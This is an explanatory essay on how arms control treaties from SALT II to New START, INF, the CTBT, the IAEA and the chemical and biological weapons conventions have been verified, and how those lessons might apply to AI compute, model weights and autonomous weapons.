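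Under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979, also in the Federation of American Scientists' collection), a missile type that had flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles counted as MIRVed. Every launcher of a kind tested for such missiles counted towards a limit of 1,200, even if it held a single-warhead missile. The treaty also limited each existing type of ICBM to the most reentry vehicles it had carried in a test, which was ten for the Soviet RS-20 (called the SS-18 by NATO). If a missile went through the manoeuvre for releasing an eleventh warhead, that counted as a release even if it dropped nothing.

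SALT II still had no ceiling on total warheads. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, added one by giving each type of missile an agreed number of warheads. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* shows that existing types took their numbers from a memorandum attached to the treaty, while any new type would count at the maximum it had carried in flight tests. The calculation for each type is simple:

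counted warheads = missiles deployed × agreed number for that type

The two sides' declarations of September 1990 give these results for four types:

| Missile | Deployed | Agreed number | Counted warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| Minuteman III (US) | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Peacekeeper (US) | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Minuteman II (US) | 450 | 1 | 450 |

START I required the Soviet Union to halve its SS-18 force to 154 missiles, which counted as 1,540 warheads. American analysts could check much of this without having to find any warheads, by watching 154 silos being blown up.

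The rule's drawback was that it could miss warheads added in secret. The Minuteman III had flown with as many as seven reentry vehicles, although the United States said it had never deployed the missile with more than three. Had it loaded all 500 missiles with seven, they would have carried 3,500 warheads, 2,000 more than the treaty counted, and the silos would have looked the same. START I reduced this risk by letting inspectors look at the front ends of a few missiles each year.

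The rule could also overcount MIRVed launchers. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, some silos held single-warhead missiles but looked like neighbouring silos for MIRVed ones. SALT II counted every ICBM launcher in both areas as MIRVed. The ambiguity put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage, which gave it a reason to make its silos distinguishable in future.

The counting rules were most lenient for bombers. START I counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, although an American B-2 can carry 16 nuclear bombs. Negotiators accepted this partly because bombers take hours to arrive and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. New START, which later replaced START I, counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. The United States has fewer than 70 nuclear-capable bombers, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that up to 800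 nuclear weapons are available for them.

When two types of equipment looked too similar to count separately, negotiators could require their owner to change one of them. SALT II gave the Soviet Union six months to alter 31 Myasishchev bombers that had been converted into tankers, so that American satellite images would show they could no longer work as bombers. The Senate never ratified SALT II, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that both countries honoured its terms until 1986. President Reagan then abandoned it, citing Soviet violations that included a second new type of ICBM and the encryption of missile-test data, which greatly weakens rules based on tests by hiding the results.

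### Declarations and short-notice inspections

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. It replaced the agreed number of warheads attributed to each ballistic missile with the number actually on it, which neither side could have determined by satellite alone.

Each country declared the number and location of its missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year, and reported changes in between. Every missile had a unique identifier, so one with an unlisted number would be a violation wherever an inspector found it. Each country could also make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspecting country gave 32 hours' notice that a team was coming but named the base only after the team had landed. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors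 then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the reentry vehicles, which stayed covered to hide their design.

A small sample can deter cheating if the cheater doesn't know which missiles the inspectors will pick. If a country overloads a fraction f of its missiles and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When a tenth of the missiles are overloaded, ten checks have a 65 per cent chance of finding one, and twenty have an 88 per cent chance. The declaration makes this possible. Baker points out that if Russia reported only a national total, an inspector would have to visit many bases to disprove it, whereas a single visit can disprove a false figure for one base. But random checks of declared missiles can't detect missiles that a country has left off the list, so each side still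 depended on its satellites and spies to look for those.

This system stopped working well before the treaty ended. Both sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to allow them again. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that he gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States then did the same. After that, American estimates became noticeably less precise. In its compliance report for 2024, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department judged that Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number.

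New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised further dialogue, but announced no replacement treaty, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* (Kang).

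For now, any restraint on deployed warheads is informal and nobody inspects it. The danger is breakout, because both countries have spare warheads and room for them on existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could increase the warheads on its ICBMs from 400 to at most 800, and that both countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if they filled every available space. It considers this highly unlikely, and expects loading the American submarines alone to take many months.

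### Living at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is in one respect easier to check than a limit, because a single banned missile proves a violation. But the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, also assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked so alike that the Soviet Union could have shipped SS-20s as SS-25s.

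The United States was therefore allowed to keep inspectors at the factory permanently. About thirty Americans lived beside it for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. The Americans watched the factory's fenced perimeter but could not move freely inside. Anything big enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, where they measured it and, if necessary, X-rayed it. They could also look inside a few of the missile canisters each year. Smaller items left unexamined, so the Soviet Union could keep most of what happened inside the plant secret.

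The missiles left Votkinsk without warheads, so inspectors needed another method at the bases where crews kept them ready to fire. Plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through the launch canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the neutron patterns outside their canisters differed. Inspectors compared their readings with an agreed benchmark, which let them rule out a hidden SS-20 without opening the canister or learning how the warhead worked.

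This example is the basis for Help Net Security's complaint that inspectors have nothing to measure in a model's behaviour. But the neutron detector's task was far easier, because the negotiators had written the treaty so that it only had to distinguish one known missile from another.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American intelligence had discovered without inspectors. Detecting the violation did not make Russia comply, and the United States withdrew from the treaty over it in 2019.

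### Listening for explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies on a worldwide network of sensors. The full plan is for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and roughly 300 of these 337 facilities are running. Seismic stations detect shocks in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. The remaining stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also test for radioactive gases.

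Analysts locate an event by comparing when its waves reach different stations. The shape of the waves usually shows whether it was an earthquake or an explosion, but a large chemical explosion can look much like a small nuclear one, so radioactive traces are the best proof of a nuclear test. When North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, with a force of less than a thousand tons of TNT, 22 of the network's seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected radioactive xenon that analysts traced to the test.

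Governments care about nuclear tests mainly as a proxy for weapons development, since their rivals need tests to develop advanced warheads with confidence. A simpler bomb may not require one. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first. Even a monitoring network that detected every test would therefore miss some nuclear programmes.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. On-site inspections under the treaty can't begin until it comes into force, but its sensors already operate and states share the data.

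### Inspectors inside a country

Panda and McKeon call the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programmes intra-state verification, to distinguish them from the inter-state verification used in arms control. They note that people writing about AI usually borrow the IAEA's model for checks on how a country uses its computing power. That model is a limited precedent for an American-Chinese treaty, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets both countries keep their nuclear weapons and does not subject those weapons to IAEA inspection.

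The IAEA's work resembles an audit. A country declares its nuclear facilities, and their operators keep accounts of the material inside. Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Then they check whether the books balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for a first bomb, before anyone could turn it into a weapon. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. Inspections are typically one, three or twelve months apart, depending on the material, and for the most sensitive kinds the agency aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion from a declared facility. It doesn't rely on accounting alone, because small measurement errors matter in large plants. If a plant processes 8,000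 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The worst failures of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) happened outside the facilities that countries had declared to it. Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret around 1990 while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the IAEA visit many more places and look for stray particles of nuclear material. Many countries have adopted it, but it is voluntary. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work.

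Baker concludes that the strongest version of each system has had no known major failures. These versions are the IAEA's work under the Additional Protocol, the inspections under INF, START I and New START, and the test-ban network. This is encouraging, but the record would not include violations that stayed secret, and few countries are known to have attempted serious ones under these systems. His account also suggests that strong systems tend to grow out of weaker ones that have failed or proved tolerable.

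The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Baker puts the agency's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on chemical weapons in 193 member states, has about 100 inspectors. They visit chemical plants, and they watched members destroy some 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, a job completed in 2023. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at about 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

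No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that states are reluctant to formally accuse a violator that has a powerful protector. For an AI treaty, they propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

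### Patterns across treaties, and a treaty without inspectors

Their proposal came from a two-day research event in April 2026 that used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University. They examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 per cent of the time. Those organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did.

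Andersson Sundén and colleagues also report that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in treaties between two countries. They infer that an AI treaty with many members would set a precedent if it protected satellites and other national sensors. But the pattern seems to be an artefact of how the database classifies treaties. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had many members and contained both kinds of clause, and the test-ban treaty also forbids interference. A broad AI treaty could copy their wording.

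In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used the same database to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and INF (53.74) scored highest. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.82. Agreements about more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the researchers attribute to politics. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they reflect what is written in a treaty more than how well it works. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17.35, even though it lets its main members inspect any station on the continent at any time.

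Some treaties have no regular inspections. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, which are small, cheap and easy to bury or store out of sight. Members report each year on their stockpiles and clearance work, and campaigners publish their own findings. Members can send a fact-finding mission if they suspect a violation, but they have never done so. They have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

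The Mine Ban Treaty is a limited counterexample to the sceptics' premise that a treaty works only if each party can observe whether the others are complying. A country that secretly kept some landmines would gain little over its neighbours, whereas a secret lead in nuclear weapons could be decisive. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which was free to use mines. They did not accuse the remaining members of cheating.

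## Why some technologies are harder to inspect than others

When cheating would matter more than it does with landmines, rivals could in principle open their bases and factories to each other until neither doubted the other's compliance, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and ask why states so seldom agree to save some of it. They don't think fear of cheating fully explains this, because enough inspectors would catch cheaters.

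Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection is difficult because inspectors see too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns what else is there and how its owner protects it, which would help a government that later wanted to attack. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

### When no level of inspection works

The mathematical model has two states, a builder that might secretly develop a new weapon and a monitor that can respond with war or an arms race. Either response would be expensive for both. A deal avoids that expense, and the monitor can use part of what it saves to reward the builder for staying unarmed. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors, who make cheating easier to detect but may also give the monitor an advantage in a war.

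The builder will keep its promise if the reward it risks losing outweighs what it could gain by cheating. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the condition is:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves, G is what the builder gains from having the weapon instead of being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The model assumes that a finished weapon becomes known at once, so the expression in brackets is the total chance that the builder loses its reward.

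Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The monitor needs at least a 33 per cent chance of noticing the effort in each period. If the weapon is more decisive and G rises to 100, the monitor needs at least an 89 per cent chance.

The builder's security sets an upper limit on τ. Beyond some level of access, the monitor would know so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the deal, and a builder that foresees this won't let the inspectors in. If the limit is 60 per cent, the two states can agree about the weapon worth 50 but not about the one worth 100. For the more valuable weapon, no amount of inspection would satisfy both governments, even though both would be better off with a treaty.

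The model also implies that some deal would always be possible, however fast the builder could arm, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance. The monitor would see the effort begin and could respond as it would have without a deal. This is relevant to AI, where sceptics worry about a sudden breakout. But a government that had dismantled its own programme to comply with a treaty might respond more slowly than one that had never signed.

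Coe and Vaynman test the argument on several arms races, including the one between the great powers after the First World War. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have seen how poorly equipped it was to do so. Kissinger's remark about the value of a rival's ignorance applies here too, although Britain was hiding weakness.

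Iraq is the most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at sites belonging to the service that guarded Saddam Hussein. He had good reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

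Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. It is doubtful that war would have been avoided. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered presidential sites and found no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction, but the United States still invaded four months later.

The arms races in the study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Still, the cases give good reason to think that a government may refuse inspectors even when it is complying.

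### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is more severe for some weapons than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain the differences using two features of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Vaynman and Volpe think that calling a technology "dual-use" explains little, because almost all military technology has some civilian counterpart.

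Four attributes help distinguish the military version of a technology from the civilian one. Physical properties such as heavy guns and armour set a battleship apart from a cargo ship, but a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may handle the same microbe. The development process can also differ if the military version needs its own equipment and production methods. Armed forces may deploy a technology in a recognisable way, as when they put missiles in underground silos while space agencies launched rockets from open pads. The last attribute is how quickly someone could convert the civilian version into a weapon, since a slow conversion gives other states more time to notice.

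Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can adopt it for new ones. Inspectors of a widely used technology may also learn about other weapons that rely on it, equipment kept at the same site, factories that could switch to military production in wartime, and commercial secrets. But an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about its owner's tanks or ships.

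Low distinguishability means that states need more inspection, while high integration makes inspection more dangerous for them. Vaynman and Volpe combine the two as follows:

| Technology | Expected obstacle | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, few uses | Little from the technology itself | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites |
| Distinguishable, many uses | Inspectors may learn too much | 16 | Warships, aircraft, drones before 2006 |
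| Indistinguishable, few uses | Cheating is hard to detect | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
| Indistinguishable, many uses | Both | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, later space technology |

They call the combination in the bottom row a "dead zone", where they expect almost every attempt at arms control to fail.

### What the 24 technologies show

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the Industrial Revolution. They divided a technology into more than one episode if its character changed, which gave them 29 episodes. They wrote a case study of each episode, rated its distinguishability and integration as high or low, and compared the ratings with what negotiators had attempted and achieved.

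Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was launching missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both programmes. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles were in silos and Soviet space rockets had become larger and visibly different, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

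Vaynman, who co-wrote both studies, has offered two explanations for this change. In the earlier study, she and Coe credit better satellites for the success of SALT I. In the later one, she and Volpe argue that the rockets had become easier to tell apart and that better satellites contributed little. Both probably helped, but we can't tell from a single pair of negotiations which mattered more.

Warships fit the theory well. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship long before it was finished. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but naval officials thought these were unimportant.

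Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are much harder to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States therefore needed inspectors, and could accept them because nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

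Anti-satellite weapons provide some of the best evidence for the dead zone. The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on limiting them in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, without success. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Soviet Union wanted the Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to suggest a way to verify that. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might expose sensitive military and civilian information. The administration was also developing an anti-satellite missile, which it tested against a satellite in 1985, so it had another motive for rejecting a ban.

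Drones entered the dead zone later. In 1987, when almost no civilian drones existed, a group of governments agreed to restrict exports of drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Each relied on its own intelligence gathering to check the others. Vaynman and Volpe date drones' entry into the dead zone to 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence, and find no successful arms control agreement on drones after that. The 1987 restrictions are still in force, although the United States has loosened its interpretation of them. A drone that can carry 500 kilograms is still easier to recognise than one that carries a camera, so a limit on part of a technology may last longer than a limit on all of it.

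Governments have tried several times to restrain cyber weapons, meaning software for breaking into or disrupting computers. Companies test their own defences with many of the same programs, such as Nmap, which scans a network for weak points. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban in 1996. Russia then repeatedly proposed cyberspace disarmament treaties at the United Nations, and the United States consistently opposed them. The Budapest Convention of 2001 aligned national laws against cybercrime but did not limit governments' weapons. In 2015 the United States and China reached a narrow agreement on industrial espionage, and in 2021 UN members endorsed non-binding rules of conduct with no verification.

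Vaynman and Volpe count this record as strong support for their theory, but one would expect the same record if the United States simply preferred to keep its cyber weapons. They also omit the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, although they treat Wassenaar's export controls on drones as an arms control agreement. The intrusion software controls have had only a modest effect, but they make the contrast between drones and cyber weapons less clear than it is in the coding.

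### The fermenter

Biotechnology is the main exception in the dead zone, because it has a treaty. War on the Rocks contrasts missile silos, which are large and stay in one place, with fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes. A fermenter may be used to make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may also contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. Its negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union would have found them unacceptably intrusive. The United States had already decided to end its biological weapons programme, which it considered of little military use, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

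The Soviet Union instead expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s, ostensibly to develop medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty at all might have been better than one with such compliance problems.

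Inspectors can sometimes catch a disguised programme. Iraq claimed that its Al Hakam factory made animal feed, and United Nations inspectors who visited in 1991 could not show otherwise. They later established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. Coe and Vaynman credit the exposure of Iraq's hidden weapons work to the defection of Saddam's son-in-law, but he defected in August, after this admission. The inspectors had traced supplies instead of trying to judge a tank's purpose by looking at it. They also had powers that the Soviet Union would never have granted, because Iraq had just lost a war.

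Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The draft would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001 for reasons on both sides of the transparency-security trade-off, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial secrets and American biodefence work.

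The politics were at least as important. War on the Rocks points to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. American drug companies opposed routine visits, and Iran and several other developing countries wanted Western governments to relax their controls on biological equipment in return for accepting the protocol. The United States was also running secret biodefence projects. In one, officials built a small germ-production plant in Nevada from commercial parts to learn whether anyone could detect it.

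But America's European allies, some of which had large drug industries of their own, supported the draft. The technology made inspection difficult for everyone, so it can't explain why America and its allies disagreed about the draft.

### How far to trust the pattern

The biological case also exposes a weakness in the study. Vaynman and Volpe give modern biotechnology and chemical technology the same grades: military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is little used by the military but widely used in the economy. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it. They explain that chemical companies were already used to regulation and had fewer new secrets to protect, so governments could persuade them to accept inspections. This is plausible, but the grades did not predict the difference, and Vaynman and Volpe had to examine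 the negotiations to decide which category applied.

Several other results are easy to fit to the theory after the fact. States made no agreement in three of the six episodes involving indistinguishable technologies with few uses. For this group the theory also predicts intrusive inspections over a narrow range of activities, but Vaynman and Volpe count the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons and had no inspections, as strong support. Vaynman and Volpe also defined the categories, graded the technologies and judged the fit themselves. There are only 29 episodes, with two or five in each of the extreme categories, so changing a couple of grades would noticeably alter the pattern.

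The study doesn't claim that technology decides everything. Vaynman has since given more weight to politics. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The earlier study helps identify what would make a treaty difficult, but it doesn't provide reliable odds of reaching one.

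### Where AI belongs

AI was not among the 24 technologies, but in their conclusion Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to face obstacles that states can't overcome. They argue that military systems will resemble civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and that governments will refuse to reveal algorithms that many other weapons and products depend on. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

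This forecast treats AI as one thing, but AI's parts differ. The physical part is a cluster of AI chips. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give quick grades to technologies they left out of the main study because they are not weapons in themselves. They grade semiconductors and high-performance computers as indistinguishable and widely used, along with electricity and the internal combustion engine. Nobody has made an arms treaty about any of these, but Vaynman and Volpe warn against treating that as evidence, because states had little reason to want one.

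A large cluster is visible but hard to inspect because, as War on the Rocks explains, the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

The importance of distinguishing military from civilian uses depends on the rule. A ban on training military models would require inspectors to establish a model's purpose, which they can't learn from the chips. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to a hospital and an army alike, so inspectors would not need to know who wanted the model or why. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell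 military ones from civilian ones. That would have been extremely expensive. A cap on the largest training runs would cost the economy much less, because people could still use existing models and train smaller ones.

Such a cap would not solve the problem of integration, because inspectors would still have to tell training from inference on machines that may also hold government secrets and serve millions of customers. Defenders of a treaty can reply that the largest training runs are less widespread than AI itself, and that a few dedicated sites could be kept as separate from other work as a nuclear plant is. Developers would then have to reorganise their data centres, and the inspected government would have to want them to do so.

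Model weights fit the sceptics' description much better, since a new instruction is enough to convert a model from civilian to military use. Inspecting a closed model is also unusually risky, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them and have a working model, whereas an inspector who looks inside a missile doesn't leave with a working missile. Open-weight models don't carry this risk because their weights are already public.

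Some AI applications are easier to inspect than others. A chatbot that plans lessons may run on the same model and in the same building as one that plans military supplies, so outsiders may be unable to tell them apart. Outsiders can sometimes recognise an armed drone by sight, even if they can't tell how much of its flying AI does.

"Invisible" therefore describes weights and many uses of a model fairly well, but not the clusters that produce the most capable models. Better satellites would help find a hidden cluster, but they would not reveal what a known one was computing or make its owner more willing to admit inspectors. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that inspected states need "demonstrable control", meaning proof that a monitoring tool collects only what the parties have agreed to. Researchers are working on ways to check a computation without exposing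 its contents. Both the inspectors and the inspected government will have to trust these methods, because better analysis can extract more secrets from the same data and so leave less room for agreement, as Mark Daley argues in War on the Rocks.

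## AI inside weapons and command systems

The cluster that trains a large model fills a building, but the software that lets a drone choose its own target can run on a pocket-sized circuit board. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This defines the weapon by what it does, so two aircraft could look identical even if only one is an autonomous weapon.

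The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the convention's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not give them a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations. The convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

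The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. An inspector could not recognise such a weapon by looking at it, because a drone that attacks only tanks and one that also attacks soldiers may differ only in the list of targets in their software.

### The same drone with different software

A small remotely piloted attack drone has a camera, a radio, a processor and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the video and steers the drone into its target. An autonomous version can have the same parts, plus a program that recognises a vehicle in the video and steers towards it. In Ukraine, where both armies jam radio links, some drones already use software to complete the attack if the link fails after a pilot has picked the target. With more software, the same drone could also pick the target.

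Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one. They suggest four ways states could still pursue arms control: inspecting the software, limiting the weapon's physical features, limiting its visible behaviour, or restricting the computing hardware behind it.

Inspectors can establish which program a weapon contains on the day they look. But they may also learn how to defeat the weapon, and its owner can install a different program as soon as they leave. A country that wanted to add warheads to its missiles after a New START inspection faced months of heavy work at known bases, whereas an army could update thousands of drones overnight. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until somebody solves this problem.

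### Inspecting only the part that fires

In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) tries to reduce what inspectors need to see. A drone's software has separate subsystems for navigation, communications, fuel and the release of weapons. Inspectors don't need to know how the drone manages its fuel to check that only a human can order it to fire.

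Under his scheme, governments would divide the drone into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed to them. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI. The weapon-release subsystem would be a verification zone, so they would read its code, confirm that it contains no AI and trace where its commands come from. The drone would fail inspection if a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone, because an AI might have sent it. It would pass if commands to fire could come only from a human and reach the weapon only through verification zones.

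Designers could separate the zones by not wiring them together. Where zones have to communicate, Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, a short program that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. It might let a navigation AI send the weapon target coordinates but not an order to fire. Inspectors could then concentrate on the checkpoint, which might be simple enough for them to understand fully.

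Inspectors could also look for AI chips instead of examining the code. If the weapon-release subsystem has no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly. He expects large autonomous aircraft to need specialised chips to react in time, but accepts that small drones may not. The test has also become less informative since he wrote, because many phone and camera processors now include circuits for AI calculations. Inspectors may find such a processor in a piloted drone that uses those circuits only to steady its video.

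The scheme depends on governments redesigning their weapons. The subsystems of existing weapons are often too interconnected to separate, and Mittelsteadt expects governments to introduce the zones gradually as they build new models. They would also have to keep secret technology out of the open zones, agree on which subsystem carries out the decision to use force, and accept a greater risk of hacking.

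Remotely piloted drones are harder to inspect because the pilot is somewhere else. Inspectors who trace the firing command back to the drone's radio still don't know whether a person or a computer is transmitting. They would have to inspect the control station too, and somehow make sure that the army used no other station in wartime. A drone with a checkpoint could also pass inspection if an AI chose every target and the operator approved each one within a second. Inspectors could confirm that a human has to press the button, but not that the human has judged the target.

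Zones don't address software updates, so Mittelsteadt adds ways to monitor a weapon between inspections. One is hashing, which Nevada's regulators use to check slot machines. A device on the drone could regularly compute a hash of its software and send the hash to inspectors. They would learn that the software had changed without seeing any of it, but they couldn't tell a harmless repair from a forbidden program, because either would change the hash completely. The device would also have to check the software actually running on the drone, since the owner could keep an approved copy for it to examine instead. Few armies would want a drone to send out signals that could reveal its position.

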